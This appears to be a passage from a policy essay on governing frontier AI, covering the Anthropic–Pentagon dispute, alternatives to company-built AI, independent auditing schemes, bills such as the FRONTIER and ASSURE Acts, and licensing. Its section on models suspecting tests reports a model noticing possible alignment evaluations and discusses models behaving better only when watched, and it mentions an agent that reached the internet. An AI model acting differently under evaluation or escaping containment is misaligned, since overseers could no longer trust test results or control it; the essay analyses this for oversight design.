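Sharma suggests that a board should work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could survive one. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, with an operating margin of 11 percent by the measure Mowshowitz cites, so its costs were about $15 billion. If every customer stopped paying for 90 days, the company would use up about 11 percent of the $131 billion it had on hand. A delay of several years would be harder to survive. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI.

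The fourth premise is too strong. Anthropic has made it very difficult for impatient investors to take control, and OpenAI's foundation can replace the whole board of a company in which it has a minority stake. But neither company has made sure that the people with this power will use it when a delay is expensive. Nobody outside the companies can yet point to a profitable model that these people stopped over the chief executive's objections.

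### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government, a customer of Anthropic, has given the company's principles their hardest public test so far. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

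Courts have disagreed over the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On September 25, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

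The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That worry is reasonable, since no army would want a missile whose manufacturer could change how it behaves during a war. There is also a democratic argument for the government's position, because voters elected the president and not Anthropic. On this view, laws rather than a supplier's contract should limit surveillance and weapons. But a supplier can refuse at once, while laws may take years to catch up with what a new model makes possible.

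So each side could present itself as defending human judgment, since Anthropic wanted a person to decide before a machine kills someone and the government wanted its own officials to decide how to use the tools it buys. The Pentagon's refusal to rule out either use doesn't prove that it intended to use Claude that way.

Profit is not the only threat to human judgment, since a military can want to remove people from decisions for reasons that have little to do with money. A weapon that waits for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't, so the third premise applies to armies as well as companies. Governments also used to need many people for surveillance. The East German secret police had about 90,000 employees to watch a country of 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 people. An AI system that can read everyone's messages removes the need for so many employees, and with it the chance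 that some of them will refuse to take part or tell others about the surveillance.

Profit also explains Anthropic's side poorly, because dropping the two conditions was the easiest way to keep a large customer. Insisting on the conditions may have earned the company some goodwill from employees and other customers, but it was a serious risk. Anthropic's legal form may have helped a little, because directors of a public benefit corporation can turn down a profitable contract with less fear that shareholders will sue.

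If the Pentagon had built Claude itself, there would have been no supplier to object. Objections could have come only from its own staff, Congress or the courts, and only if they had heard about the matter.

### What would replace profit

The stronger conclusion, that companies shouldn't build frontier AI at all, depends on what would take their place. Each alternative has its own pressures.

| Builder | Pressure in place of profit | Who could stop it | Concentration of power |
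|---|---|---|---|
| A national government project | Rivalry with other states | The head of government, or a legislature that knows enough about it | The strongest AI belongs to whoever commands the army and police |
| A publicly funded laboratory | The next budget, and prestige | Whoever pays for it | Slight, unless it leads the field |
| A partnership of allied countries | Rivalry with countries left out | Its leading member, and perhaps others by withdrawing | One project controls the frontier for all its members |
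| Nobody above a set limit | Profit, but only below the limit | Governments that control the supply of chips | Enforcers gain power, but nobody has the most powerful AI |

### A national project

The obvious precedent is the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. Profit played little part in it, and DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium plant, agreed to a fee of one dollar. The project began as a race against Germany, but by late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious prospect of a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left, but the others carried on, and the United States used the bombs against Japan after Germany had surrendered. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists on the project signed a petition urging President Truman to hold back, but as far as historians know, Truman never saw it.

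These scientists understood the weapon better than anyone but had no power to stop its use. The project did, however, take time to calculate whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it wouldn't. This fits the race models, in which even a builder in a hurry takes dangers to itself into account.

Secrecy makes it harder to say who could stop such a project. Congress paid for the atomic bomb, but only a few of its members knew about it while it was being built. The same could happen with AI, since a government that believes it is in a race won't want committee hearings to reveal its progress to its rival.

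Aguirre raises a different objection in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*. If one country is about to build AI that would give it power over all the others, its rivals will see a threat whether or not that country can control the system. They may begin by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories, and nuclear states could end up at war. Aguirre concludes that no existing institution could house such a project without inviting immediate attack.

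History only partly supports this. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and didn't attack the Soviet Union to remain the only one, but Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Much would depend on how certain the rivals were and how much they thought they would lose by waiting. A private company in the lead could provoke the same fear, as Aguirre accepts, but an openly military project would probably provoke it sooner.

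### A publicly funded laboratory

A public laboratory run by scientists, like the European physics center CERN, would have no shareholders and would not be under military control. It could also publish its work, which removes the reason to hurry in Gan's race model. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, Aguirre wants more AI to come from institutions chartered to serve the public, including government developers under democratic oversight and nonprofits like Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

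Public institutions also face pressure to meet deadlines. In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* because its seals might fail in the cold. Officials at NASA, the American space agency, challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The commission that investigated the accident blamed a flawed decision process and found that NASA had been under pressure to keep to an ambitious launch schedule. Profit played a part, since Thiokol had a contract to protect, but NASA had its own reasons to launch, including its promise to Congress of frequent, routine flights.

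A laboratory of this kind would also need much more money than governments usually spend on science. CERN costs its members around $1.5 billion a year, an amount Anthropic takes in from its customers in less than two weeks. A legislature that paid for a frontier developer would want results, and the laboratory would have to ask for the money again every year. The annual vote would give the public a way to stop the project, but it would also give the laboratory's director a reason to announce an impressive model shortly beforehand.

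The public projects Aguirre himself proposes avoid much of this, because none requires the most powerful AI. Governments would pay for secure chips, software with mathematically proven security, and ways to prove that a system's off switch works. A public laboratory could do this work and learn to examine other developers' models without competing to build such AI.

### A partnership of allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier AI jointly with companies at a few heavily guarded sites. The effort would start with a pilot, spend more if the pilot went well, then absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield suggests that this could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than leaving the work to large companies or single states.

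The partnership is the last of four institutions. First, each country would require developers to assess risks before training, and eventually to get approval. An international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would check that countries were enforcing their rules. An agreement on chips, modeled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, would bar exports to countries without an approved system. Companies and states would accept oversight because they couldn't otherwise get the chips, which only a few suppliers can make.

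A joint project could help keep human judgment. Merging the competitors would remove most of the rivalry between them, which improves safety in the race models more than almost any other change. Officials from several countries would have to agree on important steps, making it harder for one leader to misuse the result. A project backed by a dozen democracies would also come closer to having the consent of the people at risk than one backed by a single country, though billions of those people would live outside the member countries.

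The same merger would leave no other project to compare this one with. If its managers misjudged a danger, no independent team would be working on another approach, and dissatisfied researchers would have nowhere else to go. A thief would need to break into only one organization. Allies might also have less control than they expected, because a partnership led by the United States and dependent on its chips and companies would have trouble overruling the United States.

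The countries left out are a larger problem. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last, after the partnership has taken in the other projects. By then China might have spent years watching its rivals build powerful AI together without it. So even if the partnership ended the race among American companies, it could intensify the race between countries.

Belfield expected all this to take years or decades, but thought the first steps had already begun. One was an American executive order that required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield also assumes that better models will keep requiring much more computing power, so that only the very richest companies and states can build them, but acknowledges that the proposal would be much less compelling if cheaper methods caught up.

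### Nobody above a limit

There is little evidence that a nonprofit, a government or a joint project would take more care than a company. Public officials have rushed launches, a nonprofit board lost control of its company, and no allied partnership for frontier AI has ever existed. Anyone who wants to keep companies from building frontier AI therefore has to argue that nobody should build the most powerful systems yet.

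Aguirre would prohibit AI that acts on its own, can do almost any task, and does those tasks at least as well as people. Developers could still build systems with only one or two of these qualities, with more care the closer a system came to having all three. An AI that predicts protein shapes far better than any biologist would be acceptable because it does nothing else. So would a general assistant that answers questions but doesn't act by itself. Governments would cap the computing power developers may use, to keep them from building systems with all three qualities.

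A cap is easier to enforce than a definition of intelligence, but it gets out of date. Suppose the cap were 10^27 operations, which would cost about $1.4 billion at the earlier prices. If methods became three times as efficient each year, after three years a developer could build an equally capable model with a twenty-seventh of the computing power, for about $50 million. Many more companies could afford that, and a training run at the full cap would produce a much more powerful model than lawmakers had intended to allow. The authority would have to keep lowering the cap, and each time it would either make existing businesses illegal or give them an exemption that newcomers couldn't get.

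Waiting would also mean more deaths if advanced AI would have cured diseases. Aguirre acknowledges this loss but argues that waiting risks far less than going ahead, because almost everyone would still get the benefits once the technology is safe, while humanity could lose everything in a disaster. "Almost everyone" overstates how many would benefit, since about 60 million people die each year, or 600 million over ten years.

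Suppose superintelligent AI would have saved half of the people who die during a ten-year delay, which is optimistic. Waiting would lead to 300 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 3.75 percentage points. Someone who accepts the experts' estimates of catastrophe and thinks ten years of safety work would help substantially should therefore favor waiting, but someone who puts the total risk at 1 percent should not, at least if only people alive today count. Including future generations would considerably strengthen the case for caution.

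A limit would have to hold everywhere, or the most determined violator would end up with the most powerful AI. Governments would need to know where the large stocks of chips were and what they were being used for, which is an intrusive power even if officials never look at what anyone asks a chatbot. Still, a limit would concentrate less power than a single project that owns the strongest system, because an inspector who can shut down a data center can do harm but can't use the forbidden AI to rule anyone.

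Companies building systems below the limit would still work for profit and could still cut back on checking. Aguirre would also require people to be centrally involved in these systems and to make the important decisions themselves. If a system does act on its own, its developer would have to state the probability that it will exceed its permitted limits and give others a reason to believe that number.

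## What makes a review of an AI developer independent

A developer that has to state how likely its system is to get out of control has an obvious reason to choose a low number. People outside the company have more reason to believe that number if an independent reviewer has checked it, meaning someone whom the developer doesn't control. But a company can control a reviewer without owning it. Five questions help to show how much control it has:

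- *Who chooses the reviewer?* A company that can pick from ten reviewers can pick the most lenient.
- *Who pays?* A reviewer who needs next year's fee has a reason not to upset the client.
- *What may the reviewer see?* Someone who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the developer skipped a test.
- *Who publishes the findings?* If the company can hold back a report, the public will mostly see the flattering ones.
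- *Who must act on them?* A warning achieves little if the developer may ignore it.

The table applies these questions to four kinds of review that exist or that lawmakers have proposed in the United States.

| | Testing by invitation | Government institute | Independent verification organization | Auditors inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The developer | The government | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The developer, or the state under a California bill |
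| Who pays? | The developer or charities | Taxpayers | Usually the developer | The developer, unless a law arranges something else |
| What may they see? | Whatever the developer agrees to | Mainly the model, under a voluntary agreement | The model and the company's safety practices | Potentially almost everything, including unfinished work |
| Who publishes? | The tester, within limits the developer has negotiated | The government, if it wants to | Depends on the law; a bill in Congress would send reports to the government | Depends on the contract or the law |
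| Who must act? | Nobody | Nobody, under the present agreements | The developer, if the law requires corrections | The developer's managers, or the state if it has the power |

### Testers who want to be invited back

Before releasing a model, a developer may ask a specialist organization to test it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually arrange this through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the testing happens, what it covers and what the testers publish. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's policy chief, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes audits, and several coauthors work for organizations that test AI. They stand to benefit from more auditing, but it is less clear what they would gain by calling current audits weak.

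Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member who writes AI laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is too harsh in describing testers as the developers' subordinates, who help with public relations while hoping to be useful one day. A tester who finds a dangerous ability may tell the developer something it didn't know, and the developer may fix it for its own reasons. But readers of a favorable report can't tell whether the tester found nothing or left something out.

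A government institute doesn't need the developer's money, but it can be secretive too. In September 2026 a group of advocacy organizations complained that the federal framework for reviewing frontier models was confidential and urged President Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials have good reason to hide test results that could help someone build a weapon. It is harder to see why they should hide the standard a model has to meet, since nobody can judge whether a review was strict without knowing it.

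Access limits every kind of reviewer. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential material and judge the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. So even a good audit today depends partly on the company's honesty. Its conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

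### Private certification

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed giving developers a reward for submitting to review. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes a bargain with three steps:

1. The government authorizes and oversees several private bodies.
2. A developer may join one of them, which checks that it takes more care than the law would otherwise demand.
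3. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models can't sue the developer for compensation.

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write software that locks up a hospital's records. The hospital could sue the criminal, but not the chatbot's developer if that developer was certified. This protection wouldn't apply if an AI agent attacked the hospital by itself, since no customer had misused it. The protection also wouldn't affect civil rights or consumer protection law.

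Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing private bodies could try different methods. These bodies would oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly. They could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break competition law by sharing it directly. That is an advantage, given the doubts about whether developers can legally agree to slow down together.

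The bargain weakens one reason to be careful, which is the threat of lawsuits. If a certifier requires safeguards that stop 90 percent of dangerous requests, a developer that raised this to 99 percent would prevent nine tenths of the remaining misuse but save nothing in damages, because it was already protected. The public would therefore depend heavily on the certifier's standard. A developer that expected to lose few lawsuits would also have little reason to join.

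Lawmakers call such certifiers independent verification organizations. In 2026 Connecticut began a multi-year pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five. Certification would help a company in court but not shield it completely, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. This is better for victims than Ball's proposal, because a hospital could still argue that the certified developer had been careless. In September, California's governor signed one law that sets up a framework for verification organizations and another that creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

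### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make this kind of review compulsory for the biggest developers. Its July 22 text defines "large" developers as those that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. They would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. The developer could pay for the audit, but neither side could have a financial interest in the other. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed verification organization to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

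An official in the Commerce Department would grant the licenses. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were good enough. It would lose its license if it stopped being independent, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In that last case, it could keep the license if it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. The exception is well designed because it rewards a reviewer for reporting problems.

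The threat of losing a license works less well for rare disasters. Suppose a reviewer earns $20 million a year from each of three developers. If it fails one of them, that developer may go elsewhere, and the reviewer loses $20 million. If it passes the developer and later loses its license, it loses all $60 million. Over one year, leniency is more profitable unless the chance of losing the license is more than one in three. The chance might be that high for sloppy security that an inspector could easily find, but hardly for a danger that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm that year.

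The bill's standard is also weaker than it sounds, because it treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes. Hansson rejected the same rule for deciding when risks may be imposed on others. A private organization would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of ten or more.

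An author from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes verification organizations, describes their work as an independent crash test of the products, not an audit of a developer's promises (Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*). But the July bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and precautions, which is closer to inspecting the car factory. Inspecting the developer is probably more useful for AI, because a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company, but it leaves more room for the reviewer's opinion than testing the product does.

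Ball proposed a voluntary scheme while he was a fellow at Fathom. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* now argues that review should be compulsory for catastrophic dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. This division is sensible because customers and courts already put some pressure on developers over ordinary harm. The bill's sponsors have revised it since July, and the newsletter Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models.

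### Who hires the referee

The Institute for Law and AI objects that under most of these plans, developers would choose and pay the organizations that certify them. A certifier that set high standards could lose business to one that didn't. The institute would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approved a careless developer would have to pay for the damage, while a certifier would still collect its fee.

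This is a good answer to the question of who pays, but it only works if insurers can judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how customers supervise those models, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify customers' precautions. CSIS is writing about businesses that use AI, however, and a law could force a handful of frontier developers to show insurers more. Even then, the largest disasters would cost more than any insurer could pay.

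Brundage told Fortune that big corporate customers might demand audits before buying a model. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) adds that insurers or investors could force developers to have them. A reviewer chosen by an insurer would have much less reason to please the developer. AVERI's funding shows how hard it is to find money unconnected to AI. Its backers include Fathom and a company that insures AI, and it has accepted donations from employees of frontier developers, though not from their executives.

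Developers could also pay into a common fund, as Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry group, would help start it. No single developer could then punish a strict reviewer by ending its contract. But if the industry group also decided who got the money, developers could still act together to favor lenient reviewers.

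### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that these details matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 factories.

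About half the plants, picked at random, continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (mostly soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit. The plants then polluted less, by about a fifth of the normal spread in readings (0.21 standard deviations), and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction.

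Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the main problem was the arrangement rather than a few dishonest people. Gujarat's auditors already needed official approval, as verification organizations would under the FRONTIER Act, but they still reported what their clients wanted.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. It also concerned chimney measurements, on which two engineers should get similar results. Experts can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, so random rechecks would work better for the factual parts of a review, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised or how long its staff took to respond to an alert. More truthful reports also might not have led to cleaner air if the regulator had lacked the power to close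 a plant or cut off its electricity and water.

Company-paid auditing doesn't always fail this badly. Public companies pay the accountants who audit them, and investors still find the results useful, partly because an American oversight board inspects the accountants and can bar them from the work. Congress created the board in 2002, after Arthur Andersen approved misleading accounts at Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

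### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, set up a board of outside experts that in 2020 began reviewing its decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board and added $150 million in 2022. It can't take the money back, so it can't cut off the board's funding over a single unwelcome ruling. But the board will eventually need more money. Meta chose the first co-chairs and then helped them choose other members.

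A company can fund a reviewer that rules against it, as Meta has done with its Oversight Board. The board has considerable formal freedom. It picks its own cases and publishes its decisions, and Meta must follow its ruling on a particular post unless that would break the law. In May 2021 the board agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but said the company couldn't make the suspension indefinite. Facebook then set a limit of two years.

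The board has been weaker on access. Later in 2021, leaked documents showed that Facebook had given millions of prominent users special treatment when they broke its rules. The board had asked about this program while considering Trump's case, and it complained that the company hadn't been fully open about it. The board's formal powers had not revealed how large the program was.

The board's authority also doesn't extend to Meta's most important choices. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. The board later criticized Meta for acting hastily, but the board's policy recommendations aren't binding. A frontier developer could similarly let outsiders rule on particular features but keep for itself the decision to train a more powerful model.

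### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: technical controls on its models, an internal team that monitors safety, an external auditor and a review by its board. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

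The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls by December 31. They have until January 31, 2027, to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and they "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The order of the dates is also odd, because the auditors may start a month before the companies have standards to audit.

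The accord does poorly on the five questions. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord is voluntary and carries no penalties for missing a deadline. Even strict audits might not change the pace of development, since Gan found that audits alone don't slow a race.

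The shortage of qualified auditors may make it less risky for them to be strict. Six rich companies have to hire from a small profession in the same month, so a qualified auditor who loses one client should easily find another. But the shortage might also lead companies to hire large firms that know a lot about auditing and very little about AI.

A voluntary agreement also takes much less time to arrange than a law, and it would give auditors experience that could inform a later law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding. Until that happens, the accord is best seen as a public promise, which developers can rewrite, as OpenAI and Anthropic both have.

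### Auditors inside the company

An auditor who works at the company every day can watch how it handles an unexpected problem, while one who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. In September, for example, an auditor working at OpenAI could have found out why it took so long to stop the agent that had reached the internet, without waiting for the company to publish an account.

OpenAI has begun to let evaluators in, and Anthropic has promised to, but a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave. A California bill would have the state assign them instead. Bauer-Kahan introduced it on December 7, 2026, and describes it in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The evaluators would work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. All frontier developers would have to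 assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. They would also have to report serious incidents within 24 hours, or within an hour if lives were in immediate danger.

The bill would also let California's emergency services office order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A companion bill, SB 27, would make developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between research, safety and customers, and would have independent reviewers verify them. These figures suit an audit because people outside the company can check them.

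In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the ASSURE Act, provided that its drafters fix some technical problems, and quotes several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who also like it, speaking for themselves and not their companies. In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would similarly place government evaluators inside developers. Neither bill is law, and both could change a great deal before a vote.

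Daily contact with a company can also make an auditor less independent. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and a culture that discouraged them from speaking up. The government chose and employed those examiners, and they could see confidential records, but that wasn't enough to keep them independent.

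The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also stations inspectors at power plants, deals with this by moving them to a different plant after some years. That would be harder with AI, because there are so few frontier developers and each works differently. Auditors with an employee's access would be attractive targets for spies, so developers have a fair reason to insist on background checks. But a developer that ran those checks itself could use them to keep out people it didn't like.

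### When a model suspects a test

Even a reviewer whom nobody can influence may get misleading results. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The testers were independent and their instruments worked, but they measured behavior that occurred only during tests.

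An AI model might do this without anyone programming it to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

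Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 percent of cases where it detects no signs of a test, and never when it does detect them. A reviewer runs 1,000 cases, and the model detects signs of a test in 960. The reviewer should expect 0.4 failures in the other 40, and has a 67 percent chance of seeing none. If the model detected no such signs in real use, 1,000 similar cases would produce about ten failures. The reviewer would have to run 25,000 tests to expect ten.

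The 96 percent figure doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway, just as a driver who notices a police car may already be driving at the speed limit. But a reviewer who wants to rely on good test results has to rule out the possibility that suspicion caused them, and that gets harder as models get better at spotting tests.

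Reviewers can make their tests more realistic, such as by building them from records of real work. They can also examine what the model did in ordinary use, much as researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Both methods need the developer's internal records, so an auditor inside the company is better placed to use them than a tester who can only send questions to the model. However, records of ordinary use can reveal a dangerous action only after the model has taken it.

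## What a license to build AI would cover

An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw can report it, but usually can't stop the developer from going ahead. Licensing would give a public authority that power, because a developer would need permission before it acted, and the authority could refuse or withdraw it.

Most people who call for licensing mean that a developer should need a license to release a model. A government could also license the engineer, the company, the training run or the finished model. Each choice gives the authority a different decision to make, and other industries have some experience with all of them.

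| What needs a license | Closest existing system | What the authority checks | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Doctors | Training and conduct | Hundreds of people and many AI agents build one model |
| The company | Banks | Management, finances and controls | A bank's losses are in money, and nobody has a similar measure of AI danger |
| The training run | Nuclear plants | The plan, before work starts | The plan doesn't show what the model will be able to do |
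| The finished model | Aircraft designs | Test results | Users and developers keep changing what the model can do |
| The release | Medicines | Benefits and risks for a stated use | A general-purpose model has no stated use |

An American company must submit a design and a safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before building a nuclear reactor. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, so they can estimate the chance of an accident from the plans. An AI developer can state before training how much computing power it will use, but not whether the model will be able to hack into a bank. Nuclear reviews are also slow. The commission took almost four years to license the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, while a frontier training run takes months. A training license is still useful for checking things that exist beforehand, such as the security of the data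 center that will store the model's weights.

Aircraft makers need a certificate for each new design. For large airliners, regulators want any failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Once a design is certified, an airline can't add a third engine without approval. Users of an AI model make similar changes all the time when they connect it to new tools, and developers retrain their models almost weekly.

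A drug company has to show that a medicine works and is safe enough for a particular disease at a particular dose. Regulators accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a headache pill, because they know what the patient stands to gain. The same AI model may help plan a birthday party or design a virus, so the licensing authority can't weigh its risks against the benefits of any one use.

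### The missing pass mark

Nobody can yet state what result a general-purpose model would have to achieve for an authority to call it safe. Part of the difficulty is statistical. If an examiner runs many independent tests and sees no failures, the number needed to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p is roughly:

tests without a failure ≈ 3 / p

An authority that would accept one dangerous answer in a million therefore needs 3 million tests without a single failure. A computer can run that many, but if the model handles a billion requests a day, this pass mark still allows up to 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Criminals will look for requests that the examiner didn't think of, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

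The authority would also have to decide what counts as a dangerous answer. It couldn't set the same limit for instructions on picking a lock as for those on making a virus, and a loss of control may not involve any single answer that it could count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a regime needs evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that don't exist yet.

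Licensing can still work without a pass mark for safety. We don't let people drive if they can't steer, brake or read road signs, even though passing a driving test doesn't prove they will never crash. An AI authority could similarly refuse a license to any developer that can't protect its model weights from theft, stop a training run within a minute, or notice errors planted in its agents' work.

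British regulators took another approach after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator of each offshore platform has to write a safety case, which argues that the platform is safe, and can't operate until the regulator accepts it. OpenAI now writes safety cases for its own training runs, so a license could require a developer to convince a public official as well as its own managers. Safety cases suit unusual technology because the argument can differ from one platform or model to the next. But the approach depends heavily on the official, who has to spot what a clever and better-informed applicant has left out.

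A licensing authority can honestly certify that a developer has taken the known precautions, but not that a frontier model is safe. A license that appeared to certify safety might make customers less careful.

### From the 2023 proposals to Carnegie's

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the license. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a fuller argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models spread quickly. Governments would therefore need safety standards, a way to see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. One option for enforcement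 was to require a license to release a model or to develop one.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework that would require some AI developers to get a license from an independent body. It would cover developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of AI for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To keep the license, they would have to manage risks, test models before release, control their data and report incidents. These conditions concern what the developer does rather than how safe the model is, so the framework avoided, perhaps unintentionally, the problem that there is no pass mark for model safety.

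Licensing then fell out of favor. CSIS describes how the federal government came to worry more about overregulation and opposed state laws. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill was more cautious than their earlier framework. Under the text on congress.wiki, the government would set up a testing program, then use the results to draw up a plan recommending standards, certification and licensing requirements. It makes sense to find out what tests can show before setting a pass mark, but developers would go on building more powerful models while officials collected the results.

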